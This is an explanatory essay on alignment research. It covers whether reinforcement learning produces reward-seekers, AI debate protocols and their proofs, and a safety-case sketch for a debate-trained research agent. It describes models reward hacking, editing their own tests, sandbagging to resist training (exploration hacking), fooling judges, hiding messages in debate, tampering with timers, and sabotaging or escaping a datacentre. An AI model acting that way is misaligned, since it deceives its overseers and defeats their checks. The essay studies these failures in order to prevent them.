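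Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning of the kind used on language models generally doesn't make the model want reward itself, though many people who worry about long training expect it to. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward.

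The argument starts from the claim that a reward strengthens the computations that led to an action. Suppose someone rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot was attending to trash and bins at the time, so training strengthens its tendency to tidy. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because the resulting update would make it care less about tidying.

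One objection is that training selects for agents that earn high reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training task is the only red object, the agent could just as well learn to seek red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction, but people want many other things.

Under this definition, most reward hacking is not evidence that a model has reward as an aim. An agent that skips difficult tests may have learned only that skipping them works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, makes the same distinction.

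Turner acknowledged that the essay did not analyse training that starts from a pretrained model. A pretrained language model has already seen text about rewards and graders, so it may reason about what a grader will reward, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning whenever it leads to a rewarded answer. Turner also acknowledged that training on a wide range of tasks could favour reward-seeking. Each specialised skill helps on only a few tasks, while thinking about the reward helps on all of them. Open-ended reinforcement learning uses such a range of tasks, and its imperfect checks also favour reward-seeking, since a policy that follows the check earns more reward than one that follows the task wherever the two disagree.

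A reply in the forum thread *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that an algorithm that only reinforces behaviour can still reinforce a procedure that pursues reward. For example, suppose one of two levers pays half the time and the other never pays, and there is a 4% chance that someone has just swapped them. After four failures in a row on the lever that used to pay, the chance of a swap is 40%. After five, it is 57%, so the best policy is to change levers after the fifth failure. Training could produce a policy that does this calculation internally, and such a policy would also look for whatever pays when it met new levers. But it would pursue payments it can observe, which may differ from the reward the training program computes.

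Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) similarly warns that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For instance, a model that wants to pass whatever check it faces would look almost the same in training as one that wants the reward number.

Højmark and colleagues measured something that most of these motives have in common. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents. One copy learned that the grader prefers f, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while the developer prefers g, ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

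gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the developer prefers g − rate of f when the grader prefers g and the developer prefers f

If the copies wrote compact loops 80% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model influenced by neither preference would have a gap near zero, and one that followed the developer's preference would have a negative gap.

They applied the test to checkpoints from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap grew from early to late checkpoints, while the corresponding gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed comparatively flat and small. In one honesty test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had a far larger effect on whether late checkpoints kept the promise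 than on whether early ones did.

The paper version, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), defines reward-seeking as this causal sensitivity to beliefs about the grader. The definition covers models that seek approval for its own sake and those that seek it to protect some other aim, so the test cannot separate the two.

As a check, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points in the model based on GPT-OSS 120b and much less in the one based on Kimi K2.5. These are probably Yudelson and Ivanov's models. If so, the GPT-OSS model attended far more to graders after training but showed almost no wider misconduct, so it had the general tendency in the table without the aim.

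Turner's account implies that more training strengthens whatever aims formed first, and that a capable model will protect them from later changes. Højmark and colleagues instead expect reward-seeking to grow as laboratories scale up reinforcement learning. A reward-seeking model would behave well when it expects grading and less predictably when it doesn't. The o3 result supports the trend they expect, but it comes from one training run and cannot show what the model would do when it isn't thinking about a grader.

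The dispute also matters for how a developer corrects mistakes. If Turner is right, fixing the reward late in training may not remove an aim the model learned early. If the model instead seeks reward, the fix changes its behaviour at once, but perhaps only because its prediction of what will be rewarded has changed.

### Whether debate prevents the errors that spread

Kenton and colleagues see the main purpose of debate as preventing mistakes in supervision that would otherwise generalise. Their example is a coding agent that learns to change its own tests. If training rewards this often enough, they argue, the agent could come to act as though the ends justify the means. A critic that exposes the change would stop training from rewarding it, and so keep the behaviour from generalising.

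Their experiments tracked the judge's reward and reliability and the policy's accuracy on mathematics, but did not test for wider misconduct before or after training. They write that their results "clearly demonstrate the risk of misalignment from RL training", but the results show only a policy learning to fool a judge. Nobody has checked whether that policy, or the one trained with a critic, behaves differently outside mathematics.

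When Jose and Stastny repaired the exploitable tests, the wider misconduct did not appear, so a critic that kept a policy from ever learning to hack would probably prevent the wider misconduct too. But Google DeepMind's critic reduced judge hacking without eliminating it, and Dubiński and colleagues found that a mixture with only 5% insecure code still produced misconduct when the prompt resembled that code. A critic that removes most of the mistakes might therefore leave misconduct that is rarer and harder to find.

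Yue and Vance's results suggest that the kind of error in the reward matters as well as the number. A critic that catches scattered errors may be removing ones that would have affected the model's answers only to those questions. To stop a habit from spreading, the critic has to correct the judge wherever the judge is consistently wrong about a kind of task. The critic could also cause consistent errors. If quibbles about wording, like those of Google DeepMind's critic, reliably persuaded the judge on one kind of problem, the judge would repeatedly reject right answers of that kind.

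The critic's training is another possible source of misconduct, because the critic earns reward for misleading the judge and shares its weights with the proposer. The critic's instructions may limit the damage because they resemble an inoculation prompt, presenting one-sided argument as the critic's job. But in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, prompts similar to the inoculation prompt could bring the misconduct back, so a proposer might misbehave when a user's request resembles the critic's instructions.

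Researchers could test the claim by training three copies of a model on coding tasks with exploitable tests. One copy would be trained with a judge alone, one with a judge and a critic, and one with repaired tests. The researchers could then run Anthropic's misconduct tests on all three, using both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training tasks or the critic's role. Coding would work better than mathematics, because a model is more likely to link bad character to tampering with tests than to giving a persuasive wrong answer.

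## What theory would have to show before such training is run

Comparing three trained copies of a model would show what debate does to one model on one set of tasks. A developer planning a long run on work that nobody can check needs some reason beforehand to expect it to go well, and part of that reason would have to come from theory.

A safety case lays out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline the case a developer could one day make for an agent trained by debate. The agent does AI research inside an AI company, is slightly better at it than people, and could sabotage the work, for example by faking results. It runs in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours on something that would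 take people one to two weeks, receive a research paper and reset the datacentre. Debate training continues throughout. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

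Buhl and colleagues at AISI don't think anyone could make this argument convincingly with current techniques. They wrote the sketch partly to find out which pieces are missing.

The case does not depend on whether training gives models aims, because Buhl and colleagues define an honest agent simply as one whose answers are correct, and assume that any remaining error does as much harm as a skilled saboteur could manage. Most of the case also has little to do with debate, since a developer who trains against a test suite or a fixed judge still has to show that training found the behaviour the reward favours, that good behaviour lasts and that the setting can tolerate mistakes. Buhl and colleagues use debate to support the claim that a policy with a high reward usually gives correct answers.

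### Why wrong answers should lose

On the tasks that matter most, nobody can compare the agent's answers with the truth. Buhl and colleagues instead compare them with the output of an imaginary process that writes out every argument and counterargument a debate could contain and asks a judge about each end point. This process is far too large to run, and a real debate follows only one path through its tree of arguments. The developer therefore has to show that debate training gives nearly the same answers as the full process, and that the full process is nearly always right, even when slightly disturbed. Irving divides the problem the same way in forum comments. Proofs about debate mostly concern the first claim.

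Obfuscated arguments break that match, because the full process would reach the false claim while neither debater can find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a game in which the opponent doesn't have to find it. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. Alice picks one, and the debate moves on to it. In the next round, Alice says whether Bob's estimate for that claim was too high or too low, and splits the claim again. She earns reward for correctly predicting the direction of any mismatch between the old estimate and what Bob's new estimates imply. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the new estimates.

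The earlier tree has four claims under each claim for five levels, with 1,024 claims at the bottom. Suppose the conclusion is false and one claim at the bottom is false, but neither side can locate it. Bob says that the conclusion is false and that exactly one of the four claims under it is false, so he gives each a 75% chance of being true. Alice picks one, and Bob gives each of the four claims below it about a 94% chance, and so on down to 99.9% at the bottom. These estimates are consistent with each other and match how often such claims are true, so Alice gains nothing on average by disputing them, and Bob wins without knowing where the flaw is.

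Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works against any strategy Alice might use. For each strategy, some Bob limits Alice's average payoff according to how often Alice's answers are right, using computation comparable to Alice's. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. That factor is 4,096 for four claims and over a billion for ten, so Alice can split each claim into only a few smaller claims.

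### What stability demands

A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against a correct argument. Suppose all 1,024 claims are true and Bob says one is false. Alice knows he is wrong, but his estimates are off by only 25 percentage points at the top level and 0.1 at the bottom. Her reward for pointing this out is so small that it would barely affect training.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that arguments are stable. An argument has sensitivity s if its conclusion changes with probability at most sε whenever each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If a conclusion needs all of its supporting claims, its sensitivity equals the number of claims, so a conclusion that needs 99 claims has a sensitivity of 99. But suppose the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. About a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be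 wrong to overturn it, so its sensitivity is about 4, however many studies there are.

The difference in payoff between honest and dishonest play shrinks roughly as 1/s^d, where d is the number of levels, so the developer needs on the order of s^d debates to get a useful training signal. An argument with five levels of majority votes over 99 claims has 9.5 billion claims at the bottom and needs about 1,000 debates. The tree of 1,024 claims also needs about 1,000 debates, so there the game does no better than checking claims at random.

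The game rejects an argument that is too sensitive, even if it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they need stability only for usefulness, because an honest Bob can defeat a false argument without it. They suggest that future protocols could send the sensitive parts of an argument, such as mathematical proofs, to a proof checker and debate only claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

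The proof that Alice can win with a correct argument also assumes that she knows the right answer to every claim that might come up. Irving adds that Bob must be able to know what Alice knows. This should hold if the two are copies of one model and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context, but not if Alice is a much stronger model. Google DeepMind's proposer and critic share weights but reason in private, so they meet only the first of these conditions.

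Even with these assumptions, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The proof also shows that a good enough Bob exists but gives no way to build one, because its construction uses the true answers at every step. Training would have to find such a Bob by other means.

The July 2026 revision reports that the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are now co-authors of the paper. A safety case based on the original theorem would have relied on a mistake.

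### What it costs to catch a lie

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler game for the same kinds of problem. Alice splits a claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. Bob can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, and if he is right, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that claim until a person judges the last one.

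Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, when in fact most do not. She must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so a paper drawn at random from the 66 has at least a one in four chance of being one of those. Bob doesn't have to know which ones they are. If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 support it, Bob can win by pointing out that a mistake about one paper would reverse her conclusion.

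If Alice's original answer is wrong, each level has at least a 1/s chance of keeping the debate on a false claim, where s is the sensitivity, so a debate with d levels has at least a 1/s^d chance of catching her. With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, that chance is at least 1 in 1,024, and 4,700 repetitions would catch a wrong answer 99% of the time. If a person took five minutes to judge the last claim in each debate, checking one answer would take about 390 hours.

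Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honest play is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' game, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, which makes training harder. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts can do substantially better than theirs. Any such protocol needs on the order of s^d human judgements when the best available argument has sensitivity s at every level. Checking fragile arguments will therefore still take many human judgements, unless someone finds a way to use more than the verdicts.

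Debate may not be the only way to get such guarantees. Li and colleagues cite work by Chen, Kalai and Xi that uses a single prover with no opponent. One of its results covers computations that give the same answer even if a small fraction of the human judgements are corrupted, a condition closely related to stability.

The amount the judge has to read is a smaller problem. In the 2026 paper *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a computation with a million steps, the pointer takes 20 bits and the other three items take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits. A billion steps would take 33. The paper proves that, for every problem debate can settle efficiently in the 2018 theory, the judge needs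 to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, as the 2018 theorem did, so Bob can always find the faulty step. In an obfuscated argument, he can't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still read so little with realistic debaters, or when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters don't know. The result is still good news for using people as judges, since a person can judge one disputed step without reading the whole million-token record.

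### Judges who err, and verdicts that carry a message

No proof about a protocol shows that the full process would usually be right. Buhl and colleagues see several ways it might be wrong. Some true claims may have no good step-by-step argument, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project will fail. A false claim may get through if Alice changes the meaning of a word between parts of the argument, as the physics debater did with "the iceberg". Prover-estimator debate does not prevent this, though other protocols do.

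Human judges also make mistakes. Training averages out random mistakes but reinforces systematic ones. The model that predicts most of their verdicts could add its own errors, or even deliberately misrepresent the verdicts. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring people's errors on questions with known answers, but admit that the results might not carry over to other questions. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Training against an AI judge without debate needs a stronger assumption about the quality of human input, because the judge rates the whole answer and not just the last disputed claim.

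*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even a correct verdict may not be enough. Suppose a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true. It can choose evidence that also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which the judge wasn't asked to decide. Every statement is accurate and the debater wins, but the judge also comes away with the opinion about the cause that the debater chose.

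They study this in an earlier protocol in which Alice reports the probability of each step of a computation and Bob can challenge any report. The rules have to tolerate small inaccuracies, so Alice can shift every report slightly up or down to send a hidden message. For the least sensitive computations they consider, a shift of up to about 0.04 percentage points barely changes who wins. The amount the judge could learn grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift. At a shift of 0.04 percentage points, it becomes substantial after some millions of steps, up to a constant factor.

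Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy, which lets Bob also challenge the average error over a window of recent steps. With a window of 10,000 steps, the largest steady shift that goes undetected is about six times smaller, and the message leaks about 40 times more slowly. The check gives the judge more work and deals only with steady shifts in one direction. The danger seems greatest with human judges, who remember what they read, or when developers reuse the transcripts. A frozen AI judge that starts afresh on each debate carries nothing over from one debate to the next.

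### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

A game in which honesty wins helps only if training finds the winning strategies. Buhl and colleagues break this claim into three parts. The first is that good strategies exist for debaters with realistic computing power. Buhl and colleagues want a proof of this, and the protocol papers partly provide one. The second is that training has levelled off, which they propose to observe directly. The third, that the point where it levels off is close to the best play available, has the weakest support. Algorithms can efficiently solve versions of such games small enough to fit in a table, but a neural network's strategies don't fit in one. Guan and Hou's small model, for example, failed to settle into honest play in a game designed to reward it.

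Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking. If a critic never uses a certain strong objection, the proposer never learns to answer it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to underperform selectively. These models resisted later reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research, while still doing well on related tasks. The researchers also found that current leading models sometimes reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they know enough about their training. These results show that the behaviour is possible, but they don't show that it arises in ordinary training, because the researchers had trained the resistant models to do it.

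A safety case would therefore need an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that a model isn't passing up large rewards it could earn. Nobody knows how to get a reliable one. Buhl and colleagues suggest several directions:

- Use many samples from a model the developer trusts to estimate how much reward a thorough search would find, and check that training did at least as well.
- Train another model to predict where further exploration would pay off.
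- Study the model's internal workings for signs that training stopped because the model held back.
- Freeze Alice and train only Bob against it, to see whether Alice's reward falls.

Training only Bob would be the easiest of these to try, but if both debaters are copies of one model, Bob may avoid the same arguments as Alice. Buhl and colleagues would still rather face this problem than have to detect whether a model is scheming, because developers can measure reward.

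Any reinforcement learning on a capable model needs a guarantee of thorough exploration, with or without debate. But if the reward is faulty, thorough exploration can do harm. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, policies exploited a faulty judge only after they had produced the right kind of junk output often enough. A method that forced a policy to try everything would find such faults sooner. Exploration guarantees are therefore most useful once the developer has good reason to trust the reward.

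Prover-estimator debate could also give a developer some evidence of whether training has succeeded, even without known answers. If its assumptions hold, Alice's average payoff stays above a known threshold when Alice is usually right, and falls below it when the debaters can't find stable arguments they understand. But the threshold is informative only if Bob plays well, because Alice could earn a high payoff with wrong answers if Bob held back.

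### Errors while the agent is in use

A model that does well at the end of training may do badly when the questions change, or may behave differently because it can tell that training has ended. Buhl and colleagues propose continuing training while the model is in use. Debate would evaluate every answer and action, and the developer would update the model at regular intervals with the same reward.

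The mathematics comes from Christiano's essay *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021). Let ρ be the largest loss any single decision can cause, k the number of decisions between retrainings and T the total number of decisions. Christiano aims to keep the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned model, within a constant times ρk√T. The average loss per decision is then at most about ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. But Buhl and colleagues' version adds a term for errors that remain even at equilibrium. If these make up a fraction ε′ of the answers, they add ρε′ to the average, which does not shrink as T grows.

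With ρ = 1, k = 100 and the unknown constant set to 1, the bounds are:

| Total decisions | Average loss if the reward is perfect | Average loss if 1% of equilibrium answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The loss from a decision is at most 1, so the bound is uninformative at 10,000 decisions. It becomes useful only after about a million. To make it useful sooner, a developer has to retrain more often or lower the loss from each decision. Retraining every 10 decisions would reduce the bound at 10,000 decisions to 0.1.

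Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for problems with a convex loss, roughly a single valley in which every downhill step leads towards the best solution, but the losses of neural networks aren't convex. Christiano argues informally that a similar bound should hold for the best model that training can find, but has no proof. His argument also assumes a perfect objective.

A bound on the total loss also guarantees little about the next decision. The forum comment *"Max out the regret during training" is extremely infeasible* points out that if a model has so far lost 1,000 less than the bound allows, it could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the bound. In the table's example, the bound at a million decisions is a total loss of 100,000. A model that had lost only 60,000 by then could make 40,000 wrong decisions in a row. Continued training would probably stop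 it well before that, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it would.

Online training without debate has the same benefit, but its worst case is worse. It pulls the model back towards whatever the judge rewards, so if policies learn to fool a fixed judge, further training reinforces the error. In the earlier worked example, once accuracy had peaked, more training against the same judge only lowered it.

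### A setting that can absorb the errors

Low average loss is enough only where no small group of decisions can do serious damage. In the datacentre scenario that Buhl and colleagues consider, the agent could cause harm by writing a false paper, sending out malicious code or escaping. They work through the first case, in which the developer estimates how many bad actions it would take to produce a convincing false paper, then calculates how likely the agent is to take that many in one run.

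Suppose a run has 500 actions, the error rate is 1% and sabotage takes 20 bad actions. A saboteur's errors would not be independent, and over 100 such runs a 1% rate allows 500 bad actions, enough to fill one whole run. If errors were independent, the agent would average 5 per run, and the chance of 20 or more would be less than one in a million. The developer has to rely on frequent retraining to prevent clusters of errors. If retraining came every 100 actions, the agent could take 20 bad ones before the first correction, so the case needs retraining to take effect before the agent could complete the sabotage.

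Buhl and colleagues add a check on the finished paper. A version of the model trained to find false claims in such papers debates the paper several times, and staff use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate missed a false paper half the time, ten independent debates would all miss it about once in a thousand times. But if the paper exploits a blind spot in the judge, all ten may miss it, just as the five judges in the majority vote shared the same doubt about old capitals.

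An agent could still write papers that are slightly misleading but never false, or coordinate across runs despite the resets. Christiano also warns that a world in which no single decision matters much can go wrong through thousands of small steps that people don't understand. Outside the datacentre, many systems will be able to do irreversible harm with very few actions. Buhl and colleagues have only early ideas for extending the case to these systems, such as having an agent generate many candidate actions and debating them before it takes one. This part of the argument doesn't depend on how the developer trained the agent, so developers who use checkable rewards or a fixed judge also need it.

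### Staying close to the starting model

A KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the model it started from, is a simpler safeguard when a single model is trained against a fixed judge, but it can fail even if the starting model is harmless. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for a reward equal to the true quality of an answer plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that very large errors are rare but not extremely rare. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and being no better than it.

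Suppose the starting model's reward errors are heavy-tailed, with a probability of 1/x^1.5 that an answer's error exceeds x. One answer in a million then has an error above 10,000. These errors average 30,000, so a policy that raises the share of such answers to one in a thousand gains about 30 in average reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.006. For errors above a million, a share of one in 100,000 gives the same gain at a KL divergence of 0.00008. By favouring answers with ever larger errors, the policy can keep the extra reward while its KL divergence from the starting model shrinks towards zero. If the errors were light-tailed, with a probability of e^(−x), the same gain from errors above 10,000 would need a KL divergence of about 30.

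Kwa and colleagues also prove an opposite result, that weakening the penalty enough makes the best policy as good as one likes if true quality has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and unrelated to quality. But they don't expect errors in practice to be unrelated to quality.

They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and both looked light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring strings of tokens, but using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of over 13. They conclude that present reward models probably don't have this problem but future ones might.

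A judge's verdict between 0 and 1 can't be heavy-tailed, so the theorem does not apply to training of the kind Google DeepMind ran. A bounded reward gives only limited protection, though, as the earlier worked example showed. Rewards based on raw measurements are more exposed. If a developer rewards an agent in proportion to how much faster a program runs, the agent could tamper with the timer and record a millionfold improvement, and a few such answers would outweigh all the others. Capping the reward is an easy way to remove this particular danger. The theorem also proves only that such policies exist. Whether training would find one depends on how the run goes, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and distance would grow together.

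### Proofs first or experiments first

Few researchers expect developers to wait for a complete safety case, since companies already run open-ended reinforcement learning with AI judges. Researchers disagree about where to put effort now.

One reason to start with theory is that experiments can miss obfuscated arguments. Irving thinks later experiments on debate and similar methods have been too weak in various ways to detect them, so their absence from the results is poor evidence that they won't appear. With a proof, researchers can also state what must be true for debate to work on tasks without known answers, which most experiments leave out.

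Others would start with present models. Google DeepMind's team found that its critic needed a word limit, which no theorem had predicted, and training against a realistic judge involves many such details. Elasky and colleagues ask whether debate gives a weaker judge a better signal on tasks with known answers, and they describe this question as a narrower prerequisite for the theoretical guarantees. If debate doesn't give a better signal on those tasks, the guarantees would have little practical value. Some of these researchers never expected debate to work on arbitrarily capable systems. They want to use it to supervise alignment research by models roughly as capable as people, and they doubt that obfuscated arguments will be a problem there for some time.

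The order of theory and experiments matters more if errors that experiments can't detect are common. If they are rare on the tasks developers care about in the next few years, careful experiments and regular human checks may be enough for those tasks. If they are common, successful experiments would encourage developers to extend the training to work where it fails without anyone noticing. The groups working on theory and experiments also overlap. Jonah Brown-Cohen, for example, has worked on the Google DeepMind experiments and on the prover-estimator, query and sensitivity papers.

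In theory, the amount of work debate takes depends on an argument's stability, which is how sensitive its conclusion is to errors in its parts. The papers estimate this only for invented examples. Researchers could take a few hundred finished research projects, break each conclusion into its supporting claims and estimate how sensitive it is to errors in them. If most sensitivities came out near 4, as in the drug studies, debate could in principle handle long arguments. If most came out near the number of claims, because a typical project fails when any one step fails, debate would take about as much work as checking everything, and the guarantees would cover little of the work developers want to automate.
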